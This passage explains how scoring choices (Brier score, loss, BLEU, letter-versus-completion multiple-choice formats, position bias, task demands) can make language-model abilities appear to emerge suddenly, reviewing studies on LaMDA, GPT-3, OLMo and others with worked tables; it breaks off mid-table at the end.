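One way to test whether a metric can cause a jump is to take networks that improve smoothly and change only the metric. In an interview, Schaeffer's co-author Brando Miranda called this an interventional experiment. The team chose image networks because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities in them.

They first trained autoencoders on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. As the list grew longer, the average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly. The researchers then replaced the error with a new metric, the share of test images whose error was below a cutoff c. For certain cutoffs, such as 0.003 and 0.004, small networks scored almost zero and larger ones improved suddenly.

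In other experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify handwritten characters from a collection called Omniglot. Accuracy on single characters increased with network size, but a jump appeared when the networks got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly. The same happened with LeNet, an older image-recognition network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The jump was especially clear when the researchers plotted only a few network sizes.

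The all-correct rule follows the same p^L formula as the arithmetic case, with images in place of tokens. If a network's accuracy on single digits rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of classifying ten out of ten correctly rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

These experiments show that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, even in networks unrelated to language, but not how often this happened in published results on language models. The researchers also chose the cutoffs and sequence lengths to produce jumps, and some of their comparisons are loose. For example, they plot the Omniglot jump next to GPT-3's jump on MMLU, but each MMLU question requires only one answer, so there is no sequence for the all-correct rule to score.

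### LaMDA and the Brier score

A more direct test is to rescore the models' own answers. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA because BIG-bench makes its outputs available. They found tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, then rescored its answers with the Brier score, a continuous metric that BIG-bench also provides.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, so lower is better. For a question with two options, it simplifies to (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct one:

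| Probability of the correct option | Multiple-choice grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |

When the probability of the correct answer passes 0.5, the multiple-choice grade flips but the Brier score barely changes. On the selected tasks, LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues took as support for their explanation that the choice of metric produced the jumps. This comparison is better evidence than the count of metrics because the task and the model family stay the same.

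However, the Brier score can improve without any improvement in skill. On a two-option test, the average Brier score equals

(1 − m)² + v

where m is the average probability of the correct option and v is the variance of that probability from question to question. Suppose a small model puts 0.95 on one option of each question, more or less at random. It is right half the time, so m is 0.5, v is 0.20 and its Brier score is 0.45. A larger model that also guesses, but puts only 0.6 on its choice, has the same m and a v of 0.01, so its Brier score is 0.26. The score has fallen by almost half although both models know nothing. The larger one is just less confident in its guesses.

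A model can score below 0.25 only if its m is above 0.5, so its probabilities must carry some information about the answers. A smooth fall from 0.45 to 0.26 is not evidence that they do.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who trained more than 30 language models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also warn that a falling Brier score does not always mean improvement on the task. They challenge the LaMDA result on four tasks by giving the Brier scores of random guessing, which are 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. A model gets these scores if it divides its probability equally among two, two, four and five options respectively, and the squared differences are averaged over the options.

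Wei and colleagues had argued that a lack of partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation, because many classification tasks, where the model only picks an option, also show jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice grade is itself discontinuous, as the table illustrates. The problem with this explanation is that published curves are flat at chance, which is 50% for two options, whereas the grade would stay at 0% if the probability of the correct option rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on every two-option question.

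On two-option questions, a model at chance already gives the correct option the higher probability half the time. If its probabilities for the correct option are spread evenly between 0 and 1, increasing each by 0.05 raises accuracy from 50% to 55%, so the threshold doesn't hide the improvement.

Small models can make hidden progress while scoring at chance if they hold strong preferences unrelated to the question. If a model puts either 0.9 or 0.1 on the correct option, raising both figures by 0.05 changes none of its choices, so its grade stays at 50% while m rises to 0.55. One can therefore look for hidden progress by checking whether the correct options gain probability relative to the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues did something close to this.

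### Loss on six LaMDA tasks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. On BIG-bench, the best evidence that it doesn't explain them all is in an appendix by Wei and colleagues, who compared ordinary scores with cross-entropy loss on six tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped.

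Three of the tasks need a written answer: modified arithmetic, unscrambling words and transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, a set of symbols for speech sounds. The other three are multiple-choice. On all six, models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to chance by exact match, BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference answer) or accuracy. According to the researchers, if the loss was also flat for these models, they were not getting any better at the task, but if it was falling, they were improving in a way that the usual scores did not show.

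The loss fell on all six tasks. Wei and colleagues concluded that the scores had masked improvements, which is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues later argued. But they also found that the loss did not straightforwardly indicate where the jump would come.

On the three written tasks, the loss curves bent where the scores began to rise. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei describes the loss on modified arithmetic as slightly smoother than the score, but the loss on phonetic transliteration still has a large kink that breaks the trend. Exact match cannot have caused this kink, because the loss does not use it.

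However, the kink in the loss could partly reflect extra training text. According to a table in Wei and colleagues' paper, the LaMDA models between 0.45 and 29 billion parameters trained on 132 to 150 billion tokens each, the 69-billion model on 292 billion, and the 137-billion model on 674 billion. The amount of training text therefore rose sharply at about the size where the jumps appeared. This cannot explain every jump on BIG-bench, since the GPT-3 models all trained on 300 billion tokens and their scores also jumped on modified arithmetic.

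On the multiple-choice tasks, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the correct one, even though the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. They attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The two guessing models from the Brier example show the same effect. The one that puts 0.95 on its choice has an average loss of 1.52 on the correct option, and the one that puts 0.6 on its choice has 0.71. The loss on the wrong option falls by the same amount. Falling loss on the correct answer therefore doesn't show that the small models were getting better at these three tasks.

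At some larger model size, the average log-probabilities of correct and wrong options moved apart, and accuracy rose substantially over the same range of sizes. This counts against hidden progress in smaller models, because if they had been slowly learning to prefer correct answers, the gap should have grown before accuracy rose. But a small gap would be hard to see in the averages, especially on the logical arguments task, which has 32 questions.

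### Jumps under partial-credit scores

Wei and colleagues also scored three emergent tasks with written answers under every metric that BIG-bench provides for them, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit. The jump appeared at the same scale under every metric, as Wei points out in his blog post. The researchers left out word unscrambling and a task about copying words because partial credit for matching words makes no sense there.

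In the conference version of their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues show that two of these metrics are sharp. BLEU counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words that an output shares with one or more reference answers, then takes the geometric mean of the four results. If any result is zero, the mean is zero, so the output "hello there general" gets a BLEU of 0 even when the reference is identical, because neither contains a four-word sequence. The other metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, can combine matching parts from several references, which helps accurate models disproportionately. In their simulations, it dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

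For longer answers, a rough calculation shows how much progress BLEU can hide. If each word is independently right with probability p, the p^L formula gives p, p², p³ and p⁴ for the four sequence lengths. Their geometric mean is p^2.5, so BLEU behaves like exact match on an answer two and a half words long:

| Share of words right (p) | BLEU, roughly | Exact match, ten words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.0006% |
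| 0.5 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 35% |

BLEU is nonlinear, but much less so than exact match on a long answer. A model that got half of the words right would score well above zero. If a model family stays near zero under BLEU and then climbs, its small models probably got most of the words wrong, and a linear metric would not reveal much ability in them. On very short answers, however, BLEU can be 0 regardless of quality. Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover BLEURT, which uses a neural network trained to imitate human ratings.

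Phonetic transliteration is therefore the hardest of these tasks to explain by scoring alone, because it jumps under BLEU and also has a kink in its loss. But a real change in the model's output may not reflect a change in its knowledge of pronunciation. A small model that continues in ordinary spelling gives the phonetic symbols a low probability, which worsens both its loss and its BLEU score. If a larger model learned from the solved examples in the prompt to answer in those symbols, both measures would improve together, even if its knowledge of how words sound had grown only gradually. The published analyses by Wei and colleagues and by Schaeffer and colleagues don't separate learning the format from knowing the pronunciation on this task.

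## Multiple-choice tests: choosing a letter against scoring the answer text

Multiple-choice tests make it easier to tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or just the answer format, because researchers can ask it the same question in two ways. The letter format (also called MCF or symbol format) lists labelled options and scores the letter that the model predicts. The completion format (also called CF or cloze) leaves the options out of the prompt and scores how probable each option's text is as a continuation. On some tests, the gap between results under the two formats exceeds 50 percentage points. Researchers call this a demand gap, meaning a difference in results between an easier and a harder way of responding.

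### One question, two formats

*OLMES* (2024), by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, proposes a standard way to run multiple-choice tests. It illustrates the formats with a question from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

| | Letter format | Completion format |
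|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | The question, the four options labelled A to D, then "Answer:" | The question, then "Answer:" |
| What the tester compares | The probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" | The probabilities of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" |
| The model is right if | "B" scores highest | "iron" scores highest |

Any solved examples are in the same format as the question. Since one option always scores highest, a model that cannot use letters scores about 25%, not the 0% that GPT-4o scored on the strict JSON test. A model with no knowledge of the subject would also score about 25%.

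The completion format has a complication of its own. Every extra token lowers the probability of an answer, so long answers tend to lose to short ones. Gu and colleagues list four ways of dealing with this, where a is the answer and q the question:

| Normalisation | Score of an answer |
|---|---|
| None | ln P(a given q) |
| Token | ln P(a given q) ÷ number of tokens in a |
| Character | ln P(a given q) ÷ number of characters in a |
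| PMI | ln P(a given q) − ln P(a given only "Answer:") |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, so it corrects for how common the answer's wording is.

The choice can change which answer is selected. An invented question asks what Earth's core contains and offers three options. Counting the space before each option, "rock" has 1 token and 5 characters, "iron and nickel" has 3 and 16, and "all of the above" has 4 and 17. Suppose their log-probabilities are −7, −16 and −5 when the prompt is only the word "Answer:".

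| Option | None | Token | Character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | −3.0 | −3.0 | −0.60 | 4.0 |
| iron and nickel | −4.8 | −1.6 | −0.30 | 11.2 |
| all of the above | −4.4 | −1.1 | −0.26 | 0.6 |

Without normalisation, the shortest option scores highest. Dividing by length favours the stock phrase, because its later tokens are easy to predict from its earlier ones. Only PMI ranks iron and nickel first, because the question makes that answer far more probable than it would otherwise be.

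Real models show effects of this size. Gu and colleagues tested Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions with four options. It scored 20.2% without normalisation, which is below the 25% expected by chance, 28.6% with character normalisation, 30.4% with token normalisation and 40.4% with PMI. PMI gave the highest score on OpenBookQA for all 15 models tested, while character normalisation was best for all 15 on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. Gu and colleagues chose one method for each test, partly from such results and partly on principle. For instance, they rejected character normalisation on a yes-or-no test, although it helped some models, because it helped only by the accident that "yes" has one more letter than "no".

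### Binding a letter to an option

To answer by letter, a model has to find the right option and then produce its label. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the ability to connect options with their labels "symbol binding". The largest GPT-3 model was poor at it. In one example, it chose "A" when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, and chose "A" again after they swapped pizza and French beans.

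They measure binding by asking each question with its options in every possible order, which makes 24 versions of a four-option question. For each question they find the answer that the model chose most often and record the share of versions in which it chose that answer. The measure ignores whether the answer is right, so a model that is consistently wrong scores 100%. A model that always says "A" scores 25%, since each answer stands first in a quarter of the versions. (Picking letters at random would give about 35%, because one answer nearly always comes up more often than the others by luck.)

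On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, the older GPT-2, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, and Instruct Curie, a smaller instruction-tuned GPT-3, all scored close to 25%. That is the score for always picking the same letter, not for choosing at random, so these models probably favoured one letter whatever the options said. The largest GPT-3 did better, but scored only about half as high as Instruct and Codex, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on following instructions and on code respectively.

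Robinson and colleagues then compared the formats on accuracy. For the completion format, the table gives the best result from three normalisation methods:

| Test | GPT-3: completion | GPT-3: letter | Instruct: completion | Instruct: letter | Codex: completion | Codex: letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4% | 41.4% | 58.4% | 77.4% | 65.6% | 83.0% |
| StoryCloze | 76.4% | 70.8% | 82.4% | 97.6% | 84.0% | 97.4% |
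| RACE-m | 57.2% | 50.2% | 66.8% | 89.6% | 67.0% | 89.2% |

Going from GPT-3 to Instruct raised the OpenBookQA score by 1 point in the completion format and by 36 points in the letter format. Much of the 36-point gain more plausibly comes from a better ability to use the letters than from new knowledge of science, so a tester who used only letters would probably overestimate how much science the extra training had taught the model. The training didn't only teach a format, though, since the completion scores on the other two tests also rose, by 6 and 10 points.

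Robinson and colleagues think training on code may help models bind answers to their letters, because programs constantly use labels for items in lists. But the version of GPT-2 trained on code was no better at binding than GPT-2 itself, so training on code can't be sufficient. They suspect size matters too, since the large Instruct model was far better than Instruct Curie.

### OLMo learns the letter format during training

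The clearest record of a model learning the letter format comes from OLMo-7B-0424, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute. Gu and colleagues tested checkpoints saved during its training on MMLU's validation questions in both formats. Early in training, the letter score stayed at chance while the completion score was already above chance. The letter score began to climb after about 400 billion training tokens and later overtook the completion score, which levelled off. Plotted against training tokens, only the letter score has the shape of an emergent ability. The completion score shows that the model could already tell right answers from wrong ones on some questions before the letter score rose.

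Two finished models make the same point at a single size. OLMo-7B is the earlier release of the model, and both releases have 7 billion parameters:

| Test | OLMo-7B: letter | OLMo-7B: completion | OLMo-7B-0424: letter | OLMo-7B-0424: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.3% | 40.5% | 54.4% | 42.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.2% | 46.4% | 66.9% | 51.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8% | 70.8% | 85.8% | 70.4% |

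In the title of its announcement, the institute claimed a 24-point improvement on MMLU for the newer model. Gu and colleagues report an improvement of 26 points when the model chooses a letter and 2 points when the answer text is scored as a completion. On CommonsenseQA, the letter score rose from chance (20% with five options) to 85.8%, while the completion score did not improve. That letter score is higher than the 83.2% of Llama3-70B, a much stronger model with ten times as many parameters. A plausible explanation is that the newer OLMo's training text contained material resembling this test, but Gu and colleagues do not investigate this.

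Like the parameter counts on the 2022 list, the 400 billion tokens are not a fixed threshold. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites the developers of the small model SmolLM2, whose letter score on MMLU rose above chance only after 6 trillion tokens, 15 times as many. In *IronLLM* (2026), the letter scores of two training runs stayed near 25% on MMLU and on the Chinese tests CMMLU and C-Eval during early training, and the two curves crossed repeatedly. The completion curves were smooth and showed clearly which run was ahead. *IronLLM* therefore tracks early training by completion but reports final results by letter. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a collection of training text in many languages, uses completion scoring for its multiple-choice tests because letter scores are random early in training.

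### Copying a colour

Even with two formats, it is hard to tell whether a wrong letter comes from a lack of knowledge or from trouble with the format. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for knowledge by putting the answer in the question. One item states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours labelled A to D. Every model got every item right when it could simply write the colour, so a failure on the lettered version can come only from the format.

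They gave this test to checkpoints of OLMo 0724 7B, a later release in the same series. Its accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while some of the same checkpoints still did poorly on MMLU and HellaSwag. Steps and tokens are hard to compare across releases, but this jump would coincide with the one Gu and colleagues saw if each step used 4 to 5 million tokens.

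So the ability to use the letter format seems to appear suddenly, but the scoring rule probably sharpens this jump too. Right after the jump, the model ranked the correct letter only slightly above the others, and the margin kept growing with further training. Multiple-choice grade does not measure that margin. The colour questions are also almost equally hard, which sharpens the jump further.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that do the binding. They ran a model on the same question twice, with the correct answer at A in one run and at B in the other. Then they repeated the A run, but replaced one layer's internal state at the end of the prompt with the corresponding state from the B run. If the output changed from A to B, that layer carried the information about which letter to give. In a 32-layer instruction-tuned OLMo model, the output changed at layer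 24, mainly because of a single attention head, a component that copies information from one position in the text to another. A few heads in later layers then raised the probability of the chosen letter.

The same layers chose the letter on the colour test, MMLU and HellaSwag, although the model's accuracy on the three differed widely. This is evidence for a general letter-choosing mechanism, separate from knowledge of any subject. A model that acquired such a mechanism would improve on many multiple-choice tests at once. The mechanism is also biased towards familiar letters. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the OLMo model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29.

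### Fifteen base models in both formats

Gu and colleagues also ran 15 open base models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, on ten tests in both formats. These are the results for seven of the models on ARC-Challenge, which consists of harder school science questions, and on MMLU:

| Model | ARC-Challenge: letter | ARC-Challenge: completion | MMLU: letter | MMLU: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
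| Pythia-1B | 24.1% | 31.4% | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6% | 44.6% | 25.4% | 37.7% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6% | 47.3% | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2% | 49.7% | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6% | 54.2% | 46.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama2-13B | 67.3% | 56.2% | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7% | 69.0% | 79.8% | 60.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the eight weakest models as near random on ARC-Challenge by letter. These models score between 24.1% and 28.1% by letter, but between 31.4% and 49.7% by completion. The gap is even larger on ARC-Easy, a simpler set of primary school science questions, where Falcon-7B scored 25.3% by letter and 80.6% by completion.

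The Pythia models share one design and training recipe, so they form a small scaling curve, and letter scores alone show little or no progress along it. Between 1 and 6.7 billion parameters, the letter score on MMLU fell by a point while the completion score rose by almost 7. On ARC-Challenge, the letter score rose by 2.5 points and the completion score by 13.

StableLM2-1.6B is an exception. It is one of the weaker models overall, but it got 50.6% on ARC-Challenge when answering by letter, while Falcon-7B, which has more than four times as many parameters and a slightly higher completion score, was near chance. The ability to use letters evidently depends on the training text as well as size, so a scaling curve that mixes model families could show a jump where the training recipe changed.

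The strongest models in the table do better when choosing a letter than when scored by completion. Llama3-70B got 6.3% of ARC-Challenge questions wrong by letter and 31% wrong by completion. Gu and colleagues recommend testing every model in both formats and reporting the better result. For OLMo-7B-0424, the reported scores would then rise gradually at first and more steeply later, instead of staying flat and then jumping.

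### A model whose knowledge never changes

The arithmetic of format times answer needs a second term on multiple-choice tests, because a failure of format earns a guess instead of a zero. Suppose that an invented family of models prefers the correct answer on 50% of four-option questions at every size. Let b be the share of questions on which a model succeeds in turning its preferred answer into the right letter. On the rest, its letter has nothing to do with the options and is right a quarter of the time. Then

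score = 0.5b + 0.25(1 − b)

| Letter skill (b) | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% |
| 0.25 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 47.5% |

If b rises from 0.05 to 0.9 between two neighbouring model sizes, the scaling curve will seem to show the arrival of subject knowledge.

One can solve the formula for b by treating the completion score as the measure of knowledge:

b = (letter score − 25%) ÷ (completion score − 25%)

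| Test | b for OLMo-7B | b for OLMo-7B-0424 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 1.69 |

The results for the older OLMo are plausible, and it had little letter skill on any of the tests. The MMLU result for the newer OLMo-7B-0424 can't be right, because it puts b above 1 and b is a share. The completion score must therefore understate what the model could do on MMLU, so the difference between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of format. The same model apparently turned its preferences into letters well on science questions but badly on HellaSwag, so a model's letter skill depends on the test.

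### What the completion format misses

In the completion format, the prompt leaves out the alternatives, so the model can't handle an option such as "none of the above", and a question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense. Robinson and colleagues explain that the score also mixes up how good an answer is with how likely its words are in ordinary English. If a question asks which line comes from *Macbeth*, the correct line will look improbable because its language is archaic. Normalisation only partly corrects for this. When the model chooses a letter instead, it can compare the options directly, and the probability of each letter doesn't depend on how common the option's wording is.

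These weaknesses limit how high completion scores can go. From Falcon-7B to Llama3-70B, the completion score on ARC-Challenge rises by 19 points and the letter score by 66. Some of the 66 points come from learning to answer with a letter, and some come from knowledge that completion scores miss.

In January 2026 neither format was better overall, as Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, found when they compared both on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They gave no solved examples. The average scores were:

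| Test | Letter | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The letter format scored higher on the five tests that ask questions, and completion scored higher on the three that ask for a plausible continuation, which is what base models are trained to produce. On HellaSwag the letter format scored 36 points lower than completion, even though the same models used letters well on ARC-Easy. Poor symbol binding therefore cannot explain every low letter score, which is Lee and colleagues' criticism of Robinson and colleagues' account. Solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps, but even ten examples usually didn't close them.

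Some of these gaps probably reflect the prompts. Lee and colleagues' example completion prompt for MMLU is the question alone, without the word "Answer:", and the question begins "Which option best describes". A model might continue such a text with many things other than an answer. Lee and colleagues' 22 models average 39.7% on CommonsenseQA by completion, while Pythia-1B, a far weaker model, scored 50.9% when Gu and colleagues gave it five solved examples, an "Answer:" cue and PMI normalisation. A badly set up completion test can understate a model's knowledge about as much as the letter format does.

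Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose a format for each question, which raised the models' accuracy. However, they list the position of the correct answer among the classifier's inputs, so part of the gain could come from access to the answer key rather than from a better match between question and format.

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) define a hybrid of the two formats, in which the prompt lists the options without labels and the tester scores the text of each one. This helps to separate the demands of the two formats, because the model can compare the options without using letters. They tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish, and three larger multilingual models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared pairs of test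 set-ups that differed in only one choice to find out which set-ups track training progress best, for instance by giving scores that rise steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint.

For the small models, completion won 76% of such comparisons against the other formats and letters won 20%. For the larger models, completion won 61% and letters 38%. In Norwegian, the hybrid did best on two of the three ways Qian and colleagues ranked the choices. The comparison of formats covers only Finnish and Norwegian, and they call the differences between small and large models suggestive because they had only three large ones. They also compared accuracy with a continuous score, the probability of the correct answer. For the small models, the continuous score won 93% of its comparisons and accuracy won 6%, as one would expect if a pass/fail score hides early progress.

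These choices can reverse a conclusion. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, trained on different text collections, under two reasonable-looking set-ups. One used completion scoring and accuracy, the other used letters and answer probability, and there were a few other differences between them. The two rankings were nearly opposite, with the collection that came first under one set-up coming last under the other.

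### Scores that follow the position of the answer

When a model can't bind letters to options, its letter score depends on where the test's authors put the correct answers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. HaluEval, one of their tests, asks a model to choose between a correct answer and an invented one, and the published version always lists the correct answer first:

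| Model | Letter, correct answer first | Letter, correct answer second | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 97.5% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 18.8% | 80.2% | 54.5% |

SmolLM2-135M's real ability on this test is no better than guessing, which matches the 49% average of its two letter scores, but it would look nearly perfect on the published order alone. TinyLlama is biased toward the other position and averages 49.5%. Across all models and tests, reversing the options left the chosen letter unchanged in 45% of cases. When correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, as they roughly are in most of the tests Gu and colleagues used, this bias produces a chance-level score. On an unbalanced test, it could produce a jump or a collapse unrelated to ability.

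Not all small models behave like this. On ARC-Easy, four of the eight models did better by letter than by completion, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, while three others fell to chance by letter. Completion scoring also failed badly for Llama-3.2-1B on BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions don't give enough information, so the correct answer is "unknown". The model gave that answer to 0.6% of these questions by completion and to 47.8% by letter.

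Abbas and colleagues found that the effect of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, on accuracy depended on the scoring format. For SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, quantization to 4 bits raised accuracy by 9.8 points under completion scoring with token normalisation and by 0.8 points without normalisation, but lowered it by 13.6 points under letter scoring in the published order. The drop was 7.3 points when the letter scores were averaged over both orders.

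Across 64 such comparisons, the changes measured by completion and by letter had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas noise alone would have limited it to about 0.77. Abbas and colleagues repeated the letter tests with every option in every position, and the correlation with completion was still only 0.13, so position bias doesn't fully explain the difference. The two formats measure different mixtures of knowledge and format skill, and a change to the model can raise one score while lowering the other.

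### What this implies for MMLU on the 2022 list

The letter format may have caused some of the apparent emergence in GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla that put MMLU on Wei and colleagues' list. This is an inference from other models, because the evidence above doesn't include completion scores for the smaller versions of these three.

Robinson and colleagues note that the Gopher and Chinchilla papers used letter prompts on MMLU. Gu and colleagues say that researchers almost always test MMLU this way, and that weaker models often score near chance as a result. They tested five models that had not yet learned to use letters well. These models had about 7 billion parameters, close to the size of the Gopher and Chinchilla models just below the jumps in MMLU accuracy. They scored between 25.4% and 30.0% on MMLU when choosing a letter, but between 37.7% and 42.1% when scored on the answer text. If the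 smaller Gopher and Chinchilla models were similar, they already had some of the knowledge that MMLU tests when their scores were at chance.

The symbol-binding results for the GPT-3 family point the same way. Instruct Curie scored at the floor on binding letters to options, while the largest GPT-3 could do it to some extent, and GPT-3's MMLU score first rose above chance at that largest size. This evidence is only circumstantial, because Instruct Curie had extra training from OpenAI and is not the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 just below the rise.

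The letter format cannot explain the whole rise. Completion scores on MMLU also rise a lot with scale, from 31.1% for Pythia-1B to 60.7% for Llama3-70B, and the real gain in knowledge is probably larger because completion has a ceiling. Most likely, the format kept the small models' curve flat and made the rise look abrupt, while knowledge determined how high the score went afterwards. The five comparison models are also newer than Gopher and Chinchilla, and may have learned more at the same size from better training text.

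A continuous score would not by itself separate knowledge from skill with letters. A model that hasn't learned to use letters might put a probability of about 0.25 on each of them however much it knows, so its Brier score on the letters would also stay flat until it learned the format. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues report for MMLU under continuous scores may also reflect learning the format, wherever the scores come from letters. A better test would score both the answer text and the letter at every model size, and add a task like the colour questions to measure letter skill separately. Only DeepMind could run this test on Gopher and Chinchilla, since it has not released the models.

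## Reasoning and grammar tests given in an easier and a harder response format

Psychologists who study children have long faced the problem that letter tests pose for small models. A child can fail a test of some ability because the test also requires something else, such as understanding the question, keeping track of a fact, or holding back a first response. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. Infants of 6 to 9 months look towards an object when someone names it, before they can talk, so a test that made them say the word would miss what they understand.

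Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models. They distinguish the demands of a test from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult. Putting the same sums in a story changes the demands, because the model also has to read the story.

They predicted that such demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, so the demand gap should shrink as models grow. If so, an ability will seem to appear at a larger scale in a demanding version of a test than in an easy one. The alternative is that a weak model does equally badly on both versions.

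### Asking a model and reading off its probabilities

One way to test a language model's grammar is to compare the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Another is to quote those words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second test is harder because the model needs both the right expectation and the ability to report it. A model that reported perfectly would give "are" the same probability in both tests.

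Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models. Three were Flan-T5 models, which Google had trained to follow instructions, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The other three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. There were four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
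- picking the more plausible of two endings (an archer releases an arrow or an interview)
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- picking the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied"

Each task had three different questions or instructions and no solved examples. Reading off the models' probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The further the wording and the task were from plain next-word prediction, the less a model's answers agreed with its own probabilities. Models that did better than chance when asked about grammar did better when comparing two sentences than when judging one alone.

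Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about language doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. Other researchers had inferred such a lack after asking GPT-3 or ChatGPT which sentences were grammatical. One of them, the linguist Roni Katzir, argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, since it computes its probabilities in the same way every time and extra time would not help it. Hu and Levy answer that the probabilities a model gives to sentences are the natural evidence of its competence, and that its replies to prompts are its performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests of whether a model can track another person's false belief. A base model may be unable to reply in the required form but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different continuations.

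The direct method needs access to a model's token probabilities. OpenAI stopped providing these for arbitrary tokens from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

### Four tests and two ways of responding

Hu and Frank used four tests to study how the gap changes with scale, which Hu and Levy had not done. In two of the tests, the model had to write the answer in the harder format and choose it in the easier one. In the other two, the model had to answer a question about language in the harder format, while the easier format required only the model's probabilities.

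The first test uses digit matrices, grids of numbers with one cell missing. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed them as a text version of a well-known intelligence test, and found that a GPT-3 model outscored the average of 40 students both in writing the answers and in choosing them. One item is:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
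| 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

The missing cell is 8 2 3. In every row, the left digits are 5, 8 and 1 in some order, the middle digit stays the same, and the right digits are 3, 2 and 7 in some order.

The reflection problems come from *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022). Each has a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat? Many people would say $3, but the answer is $1.50.

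LAMBADA is a collection of passages whose last word can be predicted only from the whole passage. In one, the narrator eats breakfast under a tree and enjoys even the water. The passage ends "It almost made up for the lack of", and the target word is "coffee". The grammaticality test uses pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

| Test | Harder response | Easier response |
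|---|---|---|
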